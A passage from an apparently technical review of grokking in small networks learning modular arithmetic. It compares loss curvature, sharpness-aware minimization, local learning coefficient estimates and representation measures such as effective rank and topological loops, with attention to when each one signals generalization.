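| 0.1 | 97,967 | −17 | 70% |
| 0 | never | −50 | – |

Among the networks that grokked, those with stronger weight decay had more negative curvature and grokked earlier. The networks without weight decay had more negative curvature than those with a weight decay of 0.5, but they did not generalize within the training budget. Negative curvature means that the weights could still move to a lower loss in some direction, but that direction may not lead to a solution that generalizes.

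Xu also suggests that the task with more negative curvature in the middle of training tends to grok first, which held for two of the three seeds. But multiplication grokked first in all three, so always guessing multiplication would have been more accurate than using the eigenvalue. In the run Xu describes in detail, the first task's eigenvalue had moved back towards zero by the time that task grokked. The recovery may therefore accompany generalization, but Xu doesn't date it separately.

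The defect's lead over grokking varied widely in these networks. At a weight decay of 0.5, it was 800 steps. When Xu added a third task, a² + b², the lead at the same weight decay rose to 18,800 steps, or 77% of the time to grokking. The defect's onset preceded grokking in all 27 three-task comparisons, but these are not independent because they come from nine runs, each with one defect curve shared by its three tasks.

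The choice of onset rule matters even more at low weight decay. With two tasks and a weight decay of 0.3 or less, the defect repeatedly jumped to 100–5,000 times its baseline and fell back. A rule that takes the first crossing dates the onset to one of these spikes. The rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking, so smoothing the curve would have given a much shorter lead.

Xu repeated the intervention on the gradient with two tasks and one seed. On addition, removing 1% of the orthogonal part delayed grokking from step 14,100 to 18,100, and removing 7% delayed it to 42,600. Runs with 10–25% removed didn't grok within 50,000 steps, but a run with 50% removed grokked at step 36,900. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu reports that removing 25% delayed grokking for the same seed only to step 23,700. The step limit may partly explain the failures, as in the early experiments on frozen weight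 norms, and the failures don't establish a sharp threshold.

### Training for flatness

If flatness causes generalization, training for flatness should produce generalization. Harwani tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors weights around which the loss stays low. At each update, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original weights.

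The main experiments used one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, with 30% of the pairs in the training set. Each configuration had five seeds. Harwani estimated the largest eigenvalue with 50 Lanczos iterations on the final networks of three seeds. The results for one layer and modulus 113 include:

| Training | Runs that grokked | Final test accuracy | Largest eigenvalue |
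|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.000013 |
| SAM, ρ = 1, with weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.27 |

SAM alone reached points more than 4,000 times flatter than weight decay did, but none of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, across both moduli, both depths and every value of ρ. Low sharpness is therefore not sufficient for grokking in this setup. Part of the difference in sharpness could come from more confident outputs. Dividing the eigenvalue by the squared weight norm, as Harwani also did, corrects for the size of the weights but not for confidence.

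Combined with weight decay, SAM made grokking up to four times faster in epochs. In the network above, the mean grokking epoch fell from 5,538 to 1,639. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so the speed-up in computation was about half as large. Harwani proposes that updates toward flatter regions of the loss make memorized solutions unstable once weight decay has reduced the norm. But the combined runs in the table ended with a larger eigenvalue than those with weight decay alone, so the faster runs did not end with flatter networks.

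Harwani also constructed two networks whose Hessians have the same trace, although only one network generalizes. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each of the n training examples. The generalizing network has one for each of the four combinations of the first two entries. In both networks, each training example activates exactly one unit, and the squared size of the output's gradient is the same. The trace is the average of these squared sizes, so it can't be used to tell the two networks apart.

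With ten entries per input, 100 training examples and the scale parameter in Harwani's construction set to 1, both networks have a trace of 12. The sum of squared weights is 9,200 for memorization and 16 for the general solution, so weight decay strongly favors the general solution. The largest eigenvalue is 0.12 for memorization but at least 1 for the general solution. The general solution is sharper because many examples share each unit, so changing one of the unit's weights affects all of them. The weights of a Fourier circuit are also shared across many input pairs, which may be one reason networks that generalize can have high curvature.

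This agrees with *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which estimates the volume of low-loss weights around a network trained on modular arithmetic. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the volume shrank while test accuracy rose dramatically and training loss barely changed. Han and colleagues had concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization, partly because penalizing it delayed generalization in image and language networks. But on modular addition, Harwani's two-layer networks with weight decay grokked in nine of ten runs and ended with much higher relative flatness values, meaning sharper solutions, than the networks that only memorized. The claim that flatness is necessary therefore depends on the measure and the architecture.

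### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can limit sharpness. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. In practice, the largest eigenvalue often hovers around the limit while the loss continues to fall, a regime known as the edge of stability.

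Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, summarize the whole Hessian spectrum in this regime with a quantity they call the sharpness dimension. They take the logarithm of the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks each direction and sort these values from largest to smallest. The dimension is the number of values that can be added before the sum turns negative, plus a fraction equal to the last nonnegative sum divided by the absolute value of the next value. For the values 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.2 and the third would make the sum negative, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5.

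They tested it on small networks without attention that learned addition modulo 97, using 100 checkpoints over 20,000 epochs. It correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy about as strongly as, or more strongly than, sharpness and the trace, which were less stable across settings. They report that the spectrum changes at the same time as the network groks, but give no lead or lag. A correlation over a whole run doesn't measure one, because two curves can correlate strongly even if one changes somewhat earlier.

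Training loss often oscillates in such runs, and an older paper, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), measures how strongly it does so in the first epochs. It finds that this strength follows a pattern similar to that of later validation accuracy. This could help forecast whether a run will grok, but an oscillation near the start of training does not show when any later phase boundary occurs.

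### Curvature and the Fourier circuit

These timing results compare curvature with test accuracy, not with restricted or excluded loss, so their relation to the three phases is an inference. The sharp drop in relative flatness comes when generalization begins, which in the standard run is the start of cleanup. The commutator onset comes after memorization but before the test transition, so it probably falls within circuit formation in Xu's runs at a learning rate of 0.001. Its lead over test accuracy varies widely, and neither the lead nor its variation suggests that the onset marks the start or end of circuit formation.

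The directions of the weight updates provide the closest link to the circuit. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and extracted the main directions from 20 consecutive updates to its attention weights. Xu moved the weights slightly along each direction and recorded how strongly the network's internal activations changed for each input pair. Xu then averaged these changes over pairs with the same sum and used a Fourier transform to find which frequencies each direction affected most.

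For addition, the three leading directions all peaked at frequency 25 or 26. Each peak contained 16–40% of the total power, compared with about 2% if the power were spread evenly. Weaker directions had peaks of 12–18%, so the leading directions were moderately more concentrated. For multiplication, a common frequency appeared only when Xu listed the numbers by exponent, as in Sivasankar's experiments. The leading updates therefore affect the network in a Fourier pattern. However, key frequencies vary between seeds, so a match to the circuit has to be checked in the same network. Xu computed these spectra after grokking, when the circuit already existed, so they can't show whether the commutator defect rose before, during or after the circuit's formation.

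## The local learning coefficient during grokking

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the region of nearby weights with almost equal loss shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. Unlike the curvature of the loss, it doesn't change when a network's layers are rescaled without changing what the network computes. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It is a local version of a quantity from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many different weights can give the same function. An observer can estimate the LLC from the training pairs alone, without knowing the key frequencies. If memorizing requires more precisely set weights than adding does, the LLC should fall when a network groks.

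### Counting nearby weights

Let w* be a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the whole number m matter less. In simple cases, m is 1 and the logarithm disappears.

With a single weight, V is the width of an interval. The loss w² stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the width is 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. For w⁴ the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

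| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1/4 |

Making the curvature a hundred times larger changes the width of the low-loss region but not the rate at which it shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The Hessian is zero both at the minimum of w⁴ and for a weight with no effect on the loss, although only the latter has an LLC of 0.

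If the loss curves upwards in each of d directions, the LLC is d/2, so we can read twice the LLC as an effective number of weights. For the single ReLU unit in the discussion of sharpness, only the product of the two weights affects the loss, so the LLC is 1/2 at both minima, even though one is 50 times sharper than the other.

### The estimator

Nobody can directly measure volumes in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions. The estimator instead draws random weights around w*, favoring those with low loss, and records how much their loss exceeds the minimum. It draws each set of weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where n is the number of training examples and β is called the inverse temperature. A larger nβ keeps the draws closer to the minimum. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss under this distribution is λ/(nβ), which gives the estimate

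λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − L(w*)).

When nβ = 30, the average excess loss is 1/60 for w² and 1/120 for w⁴, so the estimated local learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4.

The usual way to draw the weights is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Copy the checkpoint's weights w* and compute their loss on the training data.
2. Draw a batch of training pairs and compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
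3. Update the weights, using fresh Gaussian noise z for each one:
   w ← w − (η/2) · (nβ · g + γ(w − w*)) + √η · z
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Discard the losses from the early updates, called the burn-in, and record the later ones.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.
6. Run several such chains from the same checkpoint and average their estimates.

In step 3, η is the sampler's step size and γ is the localization strength. The gradient moves the weights towards low loss, the noise spreads them out, and the term with γ pulls them back towards the checkpoint.

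### How the settings change the estimate

*The Local Learning Coefficient* sets β to 1/ln n, which makes nβ about 160 for about 1,124 training pairs (40% of the table modulo 53). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) that a higher temperature (a smaller β) can work better, because a large nβ forces the sampler to take small steps and so run for longer. They set nβ to m/ln m, where m is the batch size, which gives about 26 for batches of 128.

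The localization strength is harder to choose. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), it should be weak enough for the sampler to capture the minimum's volume but strong enough to keep it from reaching neighboring minima. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the allowed radius as the scale of the measurement, so changing the radius changes what is measured at the same checkpoint.

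A simple case shows how large the effect can be. At a quadratic minimum, a direction with curvature h should add 1/2 to the LLC. With perfect sampling, it adds

½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ)).

At nβ = 30, a direction with curvature 2 adds 0.50 to the estimate when γ is 0.01 and 0.46 when γ is 5. A direction with curvature 0.02 adds 0.49 when γ is 0.01 but only 0.05 when γ is 5. Strong localization therefore makes the estimate undercount gently curved directions, which count fully under the definition, and makes it sensitive to curvature again.

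In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the local learning coefficient of one trained network, changing only γ and the sampler's step size, and got estimates that varied by orders of magnitude. They concluded that estimates can be compared only if they were made with identical settings, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult.

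One common way to choose settings is to look for a plateau. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) sweeps the step size and temperature on a few checkpoints and picks values in a range where the estimate no longer depends on the step size. This guards against an unstable sampler, but it doesn't remove the dependence on γ.

Models with a known LLC provide a further check on the estimates. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of r units. The theoretical LLC of these networks is 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed a curve with the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so both coefficients were about 13–14% too low.

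The estimates for polynomials fell below the expected value, which is half the number of coefficients. This may be because high powers are tiny for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, so the loss is almost flat in their coefficients and a localized sampler fails to detect them. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients may give the same function when the inputs are limited to a short interval, but this is less likely because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

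### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition requires w* to be a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't one. The sampler can then find weights with lower loss than the starting point. For example, if the loss is w² and the checkpoint is at w = 1, the starting loss is 1. With nβ = 30 and no localization, the sampler settles around zero, the average loss is 1/60, and the estimate is 30 · (1/60 − 1) = −29.5. With γ = 1,000, the sampler stays near the checkpoint and the estimate is about −3.3. Neither number is an LLC, because w = 1 is not a minimum.

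Chen, Lau and colleagues got some negative estimates of the local learning coefficient in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They used the same sampler settings throughout training, and at points with higher loss an unsuitable step size let the chain move to a lower-loss state. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains. They could choose the step size by hand for known critical points, but someone monitoring a new run doesn't know in advance which points it will visit.

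An LLC curve over training depends on the sampler used to estimate it. The curve can still be useful as a detector if it behaves consistently across checkpoints and runs, but a change in it could come from a change in the solution or from a change in the checkpoint's distance from a minimum.

### The first curves for modular addition

The first LLC estimates for networks that add modulo a prime came from a hackathon project in Melbourne in October 2023. In networks that had learned to add, the estimates grew almost linearly with the modulus p, at about 8p, twice the 4p expected for a single minimal circuit. The participants suggested that the trained networks in effect ran at least two circuits. They described the learning coefficient as an effective dimension, which would be 2λ in the notation used here. If their estimates were of λ itself, the gap was fourfold rather than twofold.

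The number of circuits hardly affected the estimate. Networks trained modulo 53 learned between four and seven circular circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of each other. Estimates rose slightly with network size, but less than proportionally.

To measure memorization, the team trained the same kind of network on random tables, which have no rule to learn. For moduli up to 25, the estimate grew roughly as 0.8p², the number of training examples, plus a constant. At p = 25, the quadratic term is 500, while the 8p line gives 200. The estimate for addition grows more slowly because a Fourier circuit needs extra weights only for new symbols, not for new pairs. Above 25, the quadratic fit worsened, possibly because the networks were too small to memorize the table well.

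This comparison used finished networks trained on different tasks. The team also estimated the coefficient during training on addition and found that its curve closely followed test loss, although the sampler saw only training pairs. At these unfinished checkpoints, they confined the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient so that it couldn't simply follow the gradient to lower loss. They acknowledged that these estimates have no exact theoretical meaning and depend more on the settings than estimates at minima do, but the curves looked similar across runs.

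A later replication, published with its code, again found that the LLC estimate followed test loss. In nearly the same setup, plots of the weight norm had almost the same shape as those of the LLC, and one of the experimenters concluded that the two quantities measured basically the same thing there. Computing the norm takes one pass over the weights, whereas estimating the LLC takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps per checkpoint. The LLC therefore offered no practical advantage as a detector in this setup.

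The LLC and the weight norm need not agree in general. Measuring the LLC during the clamped runs, in which Khanh and colleagues held the norm constant while the network grokked, would separate the two, because a falling norm could not explain a drop in the LLC at grokking.

### A hundred seeds

Cullen and colleagues provide the most extensive measurements. Their network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs, as in Gromov's construction, and it learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the pairs. They trained it for 100,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.00001 and batches of 128, and repeated the run with 100 seeds. Every estimate used three chains with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws each, at nβ = 30 and γ = 5.

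Training accuracy saturated almost at once, while validation accuracy (accuracy on the unseen pairs) stayed low for a long time. The average LLC rose to a peak before the network generalized, then fell as validation accuracy climbed sharply. It kept falling after both accuracies had saturated and eventually leveled off. The curves were similar with other moduli, hidden-layer widths, learning rates and weight decays.

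They also report that the LLC closely mirrored validation loss. So although the LLC peaks before accuracy rises, it may not peak before loss starts to fall, which usually happens before accuracy improves. Someone with a test set could probably get much the same warning from test loss, but the LLC would have the advantage of not requiring unseen pairs.

Cullen and colleagues don't report the length of the lead in epochs. Their curves are averages over seeds, which can grok at different times. Averaging spreads a sharp change in each run over a longer period, so the curves don't show how abruptly the LLC falls in a single network or how reliably its peak comes first.

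Cullen and colleagues compared the local learning coefficient (LLC) with the Hessian trace, which they estimated from 100 random vectors per checkpoint. The two curves stayed close until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the network generalized. Once accuracy saturated, the trace began to rise while the LLC continued to fall. They interpret this as a late stage in which the network uses fewer independent directions, while the loss becomes steeper along those that remain.

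The sampler's settings may explain much of this pattern. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, γ/(nβ) is 1/6. Near a quadratic minimum where all curvatures are far below 1/6, the formula for a single direction makes the estimate about three times the trace, so the two curves must move together. At high curvature, each direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate, however steep it becomes. If 100 directions with curvature 0.1 give way to 10 directions with curvature 2, the trace doubles from 10 to 20, but the estimate falls from 18.8 to 4.6. This is consistent with the interpretation of the late stage. The low-curvature relationship also suggests that the earlier agreement partly reflects how the estimator works and is not independent confirmation.

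Cullen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates gave lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking. They measure severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, and set it to zero if the network never reaches 95% validation accuracy. A network that stays at 100% on the training pairs and jumps from 0 to 100% on the validation pairs halfway through would score 0.5. They suggest that both trends occur because high learning rates steer training away from complex solutions, but acknowledge that they haven't derived this from the training dynamics.

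### Formulas in the opposite order

In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner compares two regions of weight space by their free energy, approximately

F = nL + λ ln n.

If two solutions have equal training loss L, Bayesian learning gives more posterior weight to the one with the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. They don't claim that the theory predicts when the move happens, since the number of training examples, n, stays fixed during training and gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning.

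They also derived LLC formulas for squaring networks with K hidden units. At p = 53 and K = 1,024, these give:

| Solution | Weights that can vary | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | output layer only | between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Late, generalizing | both layers | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

This reverses the order in their account. Even the upper bound for memorization is only a third of the value for the late solution.

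Much of the difference comes from which weights each formula allows to vary. The memorizing formula treats the hidden layer as frozen at its random starting values, so only the 53 × 1,024 output weights can vary, and the upper bound is half their number. In the late formula, each hidden unit has 106 input weights and 53 output weights. One of these 159 is redundant, because scaling the input weights up and the output weights down leaves the function unchanged. The other 158 add 79 to the LLC, for a total of 80,896 across the 1,024 hidden units. This is more than 99% of the maximum possible for a network of this size, so the formula describes a solution with almost no redundant weights. The count isn't specific to generalization, and a memorizing solution with both layers free could have an equally high LLC.

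The formula also overcounts on this task because it assumes that the data can distinguish changes in 161,792 directions. The full addition table has only 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers to match, and the training set contains about 59,600 of these numbers. At a smooth minimum of the training loss, the LLC can be at most half that, or about 29,800.

Cullen and colleagues call the late value a generic reference and say that a trained network may have a lower LLC. To account for this, they replace K with K_eff, the number of effectively distinct units, each of which adds 79. The late solution would then fall below the upper memorizing bound with at most 343 effective units, and below the lower bound with at most 35. A Fourier solution could plausibly have so few, because many units share the same few waves. But Cullen and colleagues don't report K_eff for their trained networks,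 so the correction allows the late solution to have a lower LLC than the memorizing one but doesn't establish that it does.

Their own experiments make a small, fixed K_eff unlikely. The final LLC grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, and they concluded that a wider network isn't simply a small solution with redundant units added. The effective units could still be a constant fraction of the width, such as a quarter, which would restore the expected order. The hackathon networks' estimates rose only slightly with size, but those networks had a different architecture, and the two teams used different sampler settings.

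The measured values can't show which formula is correct. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 80,896 would require an average excess loss of about 2,700 per training pair, while a network that outputs zero for every answer has a loss of about 0.5. Cullen and colleagues therefore test how the final LLC grows with p and K, not its absolute size. The measured curves provide the evidence that the LLC falls during grokking, and these formulas don't explain that fall.

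### Free energy and the time to grok

If grokking is a move to lower free energy, the size of the drop might predict how long the move takes. Lakkapragada tested this on 500 networks trained to add modulo 53. For the 168 that grokked, the study estimated the LLC before and after grokking and calculated the change in free energy, ΔF. The hypothesis, based on the Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates, is that grokking time is proportional to exp(β_eff · ΔF), where β_eff depends on settings such as the learning rate.

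Training loss is already low when the network has memorized its examples, so the change in free energy, ΔF, mostly reflects the change in the LLC. With about 1,124 training pairs, ln n is about 7.0, so a fall of 100 in the LLC would lower the free energy by about 700.

The logarithm of the grokking time had a negative slope against ΔF, but the fit explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis. However, the study is inconsistent about the sign of ΔF. It defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive if free energy falls, yet also states that ΔF is negative. With a positive β_eff, the formula predicts a positive slope under either convention. The direction of the slope is therefore weak support for the hypothesis.

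The analogy is also weak because the Arrhenius law in chemistry relates a reaction's speed to the height of the energy barrier, not to the difference in energy between start and finish. Lakkapragada says future work should estimate the barrier between two regions of weight space. The quantity tested here also requires an LLC estimate from after grokking, so it could not have given advance warning. Since the study calculated LLC changes only for networks that grokked, it can't show whether the LLC also falls in the 332 that didn't.

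### Which phase the LLC dates

The fall in the LLC most resembles cleanup. In the standard run, test loss falls suddenly from epoch 9,400, so an LLC that followed test loss would begin its main fall then. The LLC also behaves similarly to the weight norm, which falls most steeply during cleanup. The LLC's late decline after accuracy saturates could correspond to the end of cleanup or to further simplification in what Nanda and colleagues treat as the stable phase.

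In the squaring networks, the LLC peaked after memorization and before generalization, which would put the peak within circuit formation or at its end. The LLC might peak while a network holds both memorized answers and a growing Fourier circuit, because holding both could require more precisely set weights than either solution alone. Nobody has measured when the peak occurs relative to the circuit's growth.

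The shape of the LLC curve can also make the transition hard to date. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for a small network without attention that learned addition modulo 53. The LLC rose at first, then declined smoothly for the rest of training. Their measure of how many features the network's activations effectively use dropped sharply at the test transition, around epoch 60. The two measures still had a correlation of 0.91 over the run. A detector that looks for a sudden drop would miss grokking in that LLC curve.

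All of these LLC curves come from small networks without attention, while the phase timings come from a one-layer transformer trained with different settings. No published run appears to include measurements of both the LLC and restricted or excluded loss on the same checkpoints.

*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fourier components of a 48-layer transformer's embedding became concentrated in a few frequencies between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of training on arithmetic modulo 97. The paper calculates a stand-in for the LLC only in a separate, simplified model, as half the number of nonzero Fourier weights. This stand-in falls from about p²/2 to p/2, or from roughly 4,700 to 48.5 for p = 97. The simplified model's training rule explicitly penalizes nonzero weights and deletes small ones, so the fall is weak evidence of what gradient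 descent does in a transformer.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* compares restricted loss with other progress measures on a parity task, but not with the LLC. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, although one example run took about 9,600 epochs to generalize. On such a task, a detector could fire as soon as restricted loss began to fall and still give almost no warning.

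Researchers could make the missing comparison without new training, because Nanda and colleagues published their code with instructions for downloading checkpoints. They could run the sampler on the checkpoints from the standard run and plot the LLC beside both losses. A rise or peak near epoch 1,400 would link the LLC to the start of circuit formation, while a first distinct change near epoch 9,400 would make it a marker of cleanup. They would have to repeat the measurement with several values of γ, because a change whose timing depends on the sampler's settings can't be attributed to the network.

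## Rank, topology and other measures of the learned representation

The curvature of the loss and the LLC describe how the loss changes when the weights move. Other detectors describe the learned representation, the vectors the network assigns to its inputs. The Fourier solution places the numbers on a few circles, so a network that adopts it should end up with vectors that vary in few directions and form loops. Researchers can check for both without knowing the key frequencies. The representation often starts to simplify before the test transition and finishes well after it, so the time researchers assign to this change depends heavily on which part of it they measure.

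### Effective rank

Effective rank, the smooth count of a matrix's independent directions, depends on its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

Two equal singular values have shares of ½ each, which gives an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 3 and 1 have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an effective rank of 1.38, although the ordinary rank is still 2. An older version of the formula doesn't square the singular values and gives 1.75 for the same matrix, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

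An embedding made of five equally large circles would have an effective rank of 10, because each circle needs a cosine and a sine direction. For modulus 59, an embedding without this circular structure could have an effective rank of up to 59.

### When the rank settles

Truong measured the embedding's effective rank in two-layer, attention-free networks that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59. Each run held the weight norm at one of several levels, as in the clamping experiments of Khanh and colleagues, with six seeds per level trained for 200,000 steps. Since the norm could not change during a run, a change in rank provides information that the norm does not.

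Truong dates the test transition to the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 0.9. The rank counts as settled once it has completed 90% of its fall from its value at the transition to its final value, which is an average over the last tenth of training. In one setting, the rank was about 48 at the transition and 12 at the end, so it settled when it reached 15.6. The median lag behind the test transition was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The lag depends on how much of the fall may remain:

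| Share of the fall remaining | Rank in the example | Lag for addition | Lag for multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.8 | 24,750 | 25,500 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| 20% | 19.2 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

This rule dates the end of the fall rather than its beginning and uses only steps after the test transition, so it could never have produced a lead.

Measuring rank at the transition overstates it by a factor of three to five, with a median of 3.3, although two of the reported falls in rank, from about 50 to 7 and from about 10 to 4, are outside that range. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm showed the same effect. Their rank typically fell from 37 to 18 for addition and from 35 to 18 for multiplication.

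At the lowest norm level, the addition networks reached about 99% test accuracy, but their rank fell only from 46 to 42. A detector based on falling rank would miss that transition. A network can therefore answer nearly all unseen pairs correctly without a compact embedding.

In one-layer transformers without normalization, the rank at the transition was only 1.3–1.5 times its final value. The median lag was about 27,000 steps, or 63% of the time to grok. This estimate is less reliable because Truong used three seeds per setting and only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed norm reached 90% test accuracy.

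### Layer normalization and the shape of the fall

Truong then compared three architectures under ordinary weight decay and calculated how much of the total fall in rank since the start of training had happened by the test transition.

| Network | Share of the fall completed | Rank at the transition relative to its final value |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalization | 87% | about 1.5 times |
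| Network without attention | 66% | about 1.5 times |
| Transformer with layer normalization | 25% | about 3.2 times |

The two transformers differ only in layer normalization, so the comparison isolates its effect. The exact sizes are uncertain because this experiment used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps. Truong tested one possible explanation, that normalization makes a network insensitive to the scale of its embedding vectors. A transformer that normalized only the size of these vectors completed 90% of the fall by the transition. Truong rejected the explanation, having decided beforehand to accept it only if this share was below 40%.

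Given these shares, whether effective rank leads or lags the test transition can depend on the rule used to date its fall. In the transformer without layer normalization, the rank passed the halfway point of its fall before the test transition, so a rule based on that point would give a lead, while Truong's rule gives a lag. With layer normalization, both rules would give a lag.

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reported that low-rank solutions appear in all weight matrices at the same time as validation loss drops. This result is compatible with the lag Truong reports, although Truong presents the lag as a correction to it. If a network completes 87% of the fall by the transition, the two will look simultaneous on most plots, even though the last 13% can take thousands of steps.

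Rank results also depend on which matrix is measured. Truong's main result concerns the embedding, but AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found that the embedding's rank stayed largely stable under weak weight decay while the next layer's rank fell.

The rank measured at the end of a run may still change with more training. With a weight decay of 0.5, some of Truong's networks without attention grokked at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a long time. Their rank then fell to about 4 as their weight norm doubled late in training. An experimenter who stopped during the plateau would have taken 22 as the final value. Truong's procedure therefore also checks that the rank has leveled off, but a plateau can pass that check and still end later.

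### Loops in the embedding

Effective rank does not measure shape. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* uses persistent homology, which connects points within a chosen distance of each other and records how loops and separate pieces appear and disappear as that distance grows. For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides connect at distance 1 and form a loop. At distance √2, about 1.41, the diagonals also connect and fill the loop in. The loop's persistence is the difference, about 0.41. Clear rings have high persistence, while chance gaps in a cloud of points usually produce loops that fill in soon after they form.

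The study applied this to the embedding vectors of two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, with five seeds per setting. For modulus 197, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 during memorization and rose to 0.20–0.25 as the network generalized. Generalization came around steps 15,000–20,000 with 30% of the pairs in the training set and around steps 35,000–45,000 with 20%, and the loop appeared correspondingly later with the smaller training set. The loop therefore indicates the test transition but gives little or no warning of it.

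To measure the timing more closely, the study compared checkpoint-to-checkpoint changes in test accuracy with those in the topological measures. In the transformer, the topological measures changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy did. This lag is only two checkpoint intervals, and the study plots it for the total persistence of separate pieces, not for the loop. In a network without attention, the lag was close to zero. Attention may not explain the difference, because the transformer also used layer normalization, which delayed compression in Truong's experiment.

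The study measured restricted and excluded accuracy in one run, and both closely followed test accuracy. In the standard run, by contrast, keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy well before cleanup. One run is little evidence that the circuit forms later in the study's networks, but it shows no sign that the loop forms much later than the circuit.

The loop signal weakened when the researchers shuffled the training labels. With at least 20% of the labels shuffled, the transformers did not generalize within 60,000 steps. On images of handwritten digits, which have no cyclic structure, no dominant loop formed even though test accuracy improved. The measure therefore depends on the task, although it doesn't require the key frequencies.

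The direction of the change can also depend on the layer. In the network without attention, the total persistence of all loops rose in the embedding for modulus 149 but fell in the third hidden layer, from about 15 to 8–10. The most prominent loop became stronger in both places. Anyone tracking only the total would need to know in advance whether to look for a rise or a fall.

Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the activations spread in around a typical point. In the same transformers, it rose to 20–25 during memorization and dropped to about 5 when the network grokked. Unlike the loop, it also changes during memorization, so a detector that responded to any large change would signal grokking too early.

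### Complexity, separability and coverage

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) measures how short a description of the weights can be after coarse rounding. According to Truong's summary, this complexity rises during memorization and falls at generalization. The fall accompanies the test transition, so only the peak before it could warn of the transition. The LLC changes in a similar way in the squaring networks of Cullen and colleagues.

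*Two Speeds of Learning* splits a network at its last layer:

f(x) = W φ(x).

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations from the earlier layers, and the readout W turns this vector into scores. The study groups the activations by correct answer and projects them onto random subspaces. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary separates two groups in at least half of the projections. Two groups that differ along only one direction overlap in most random projections, so they have a high critical dimension.

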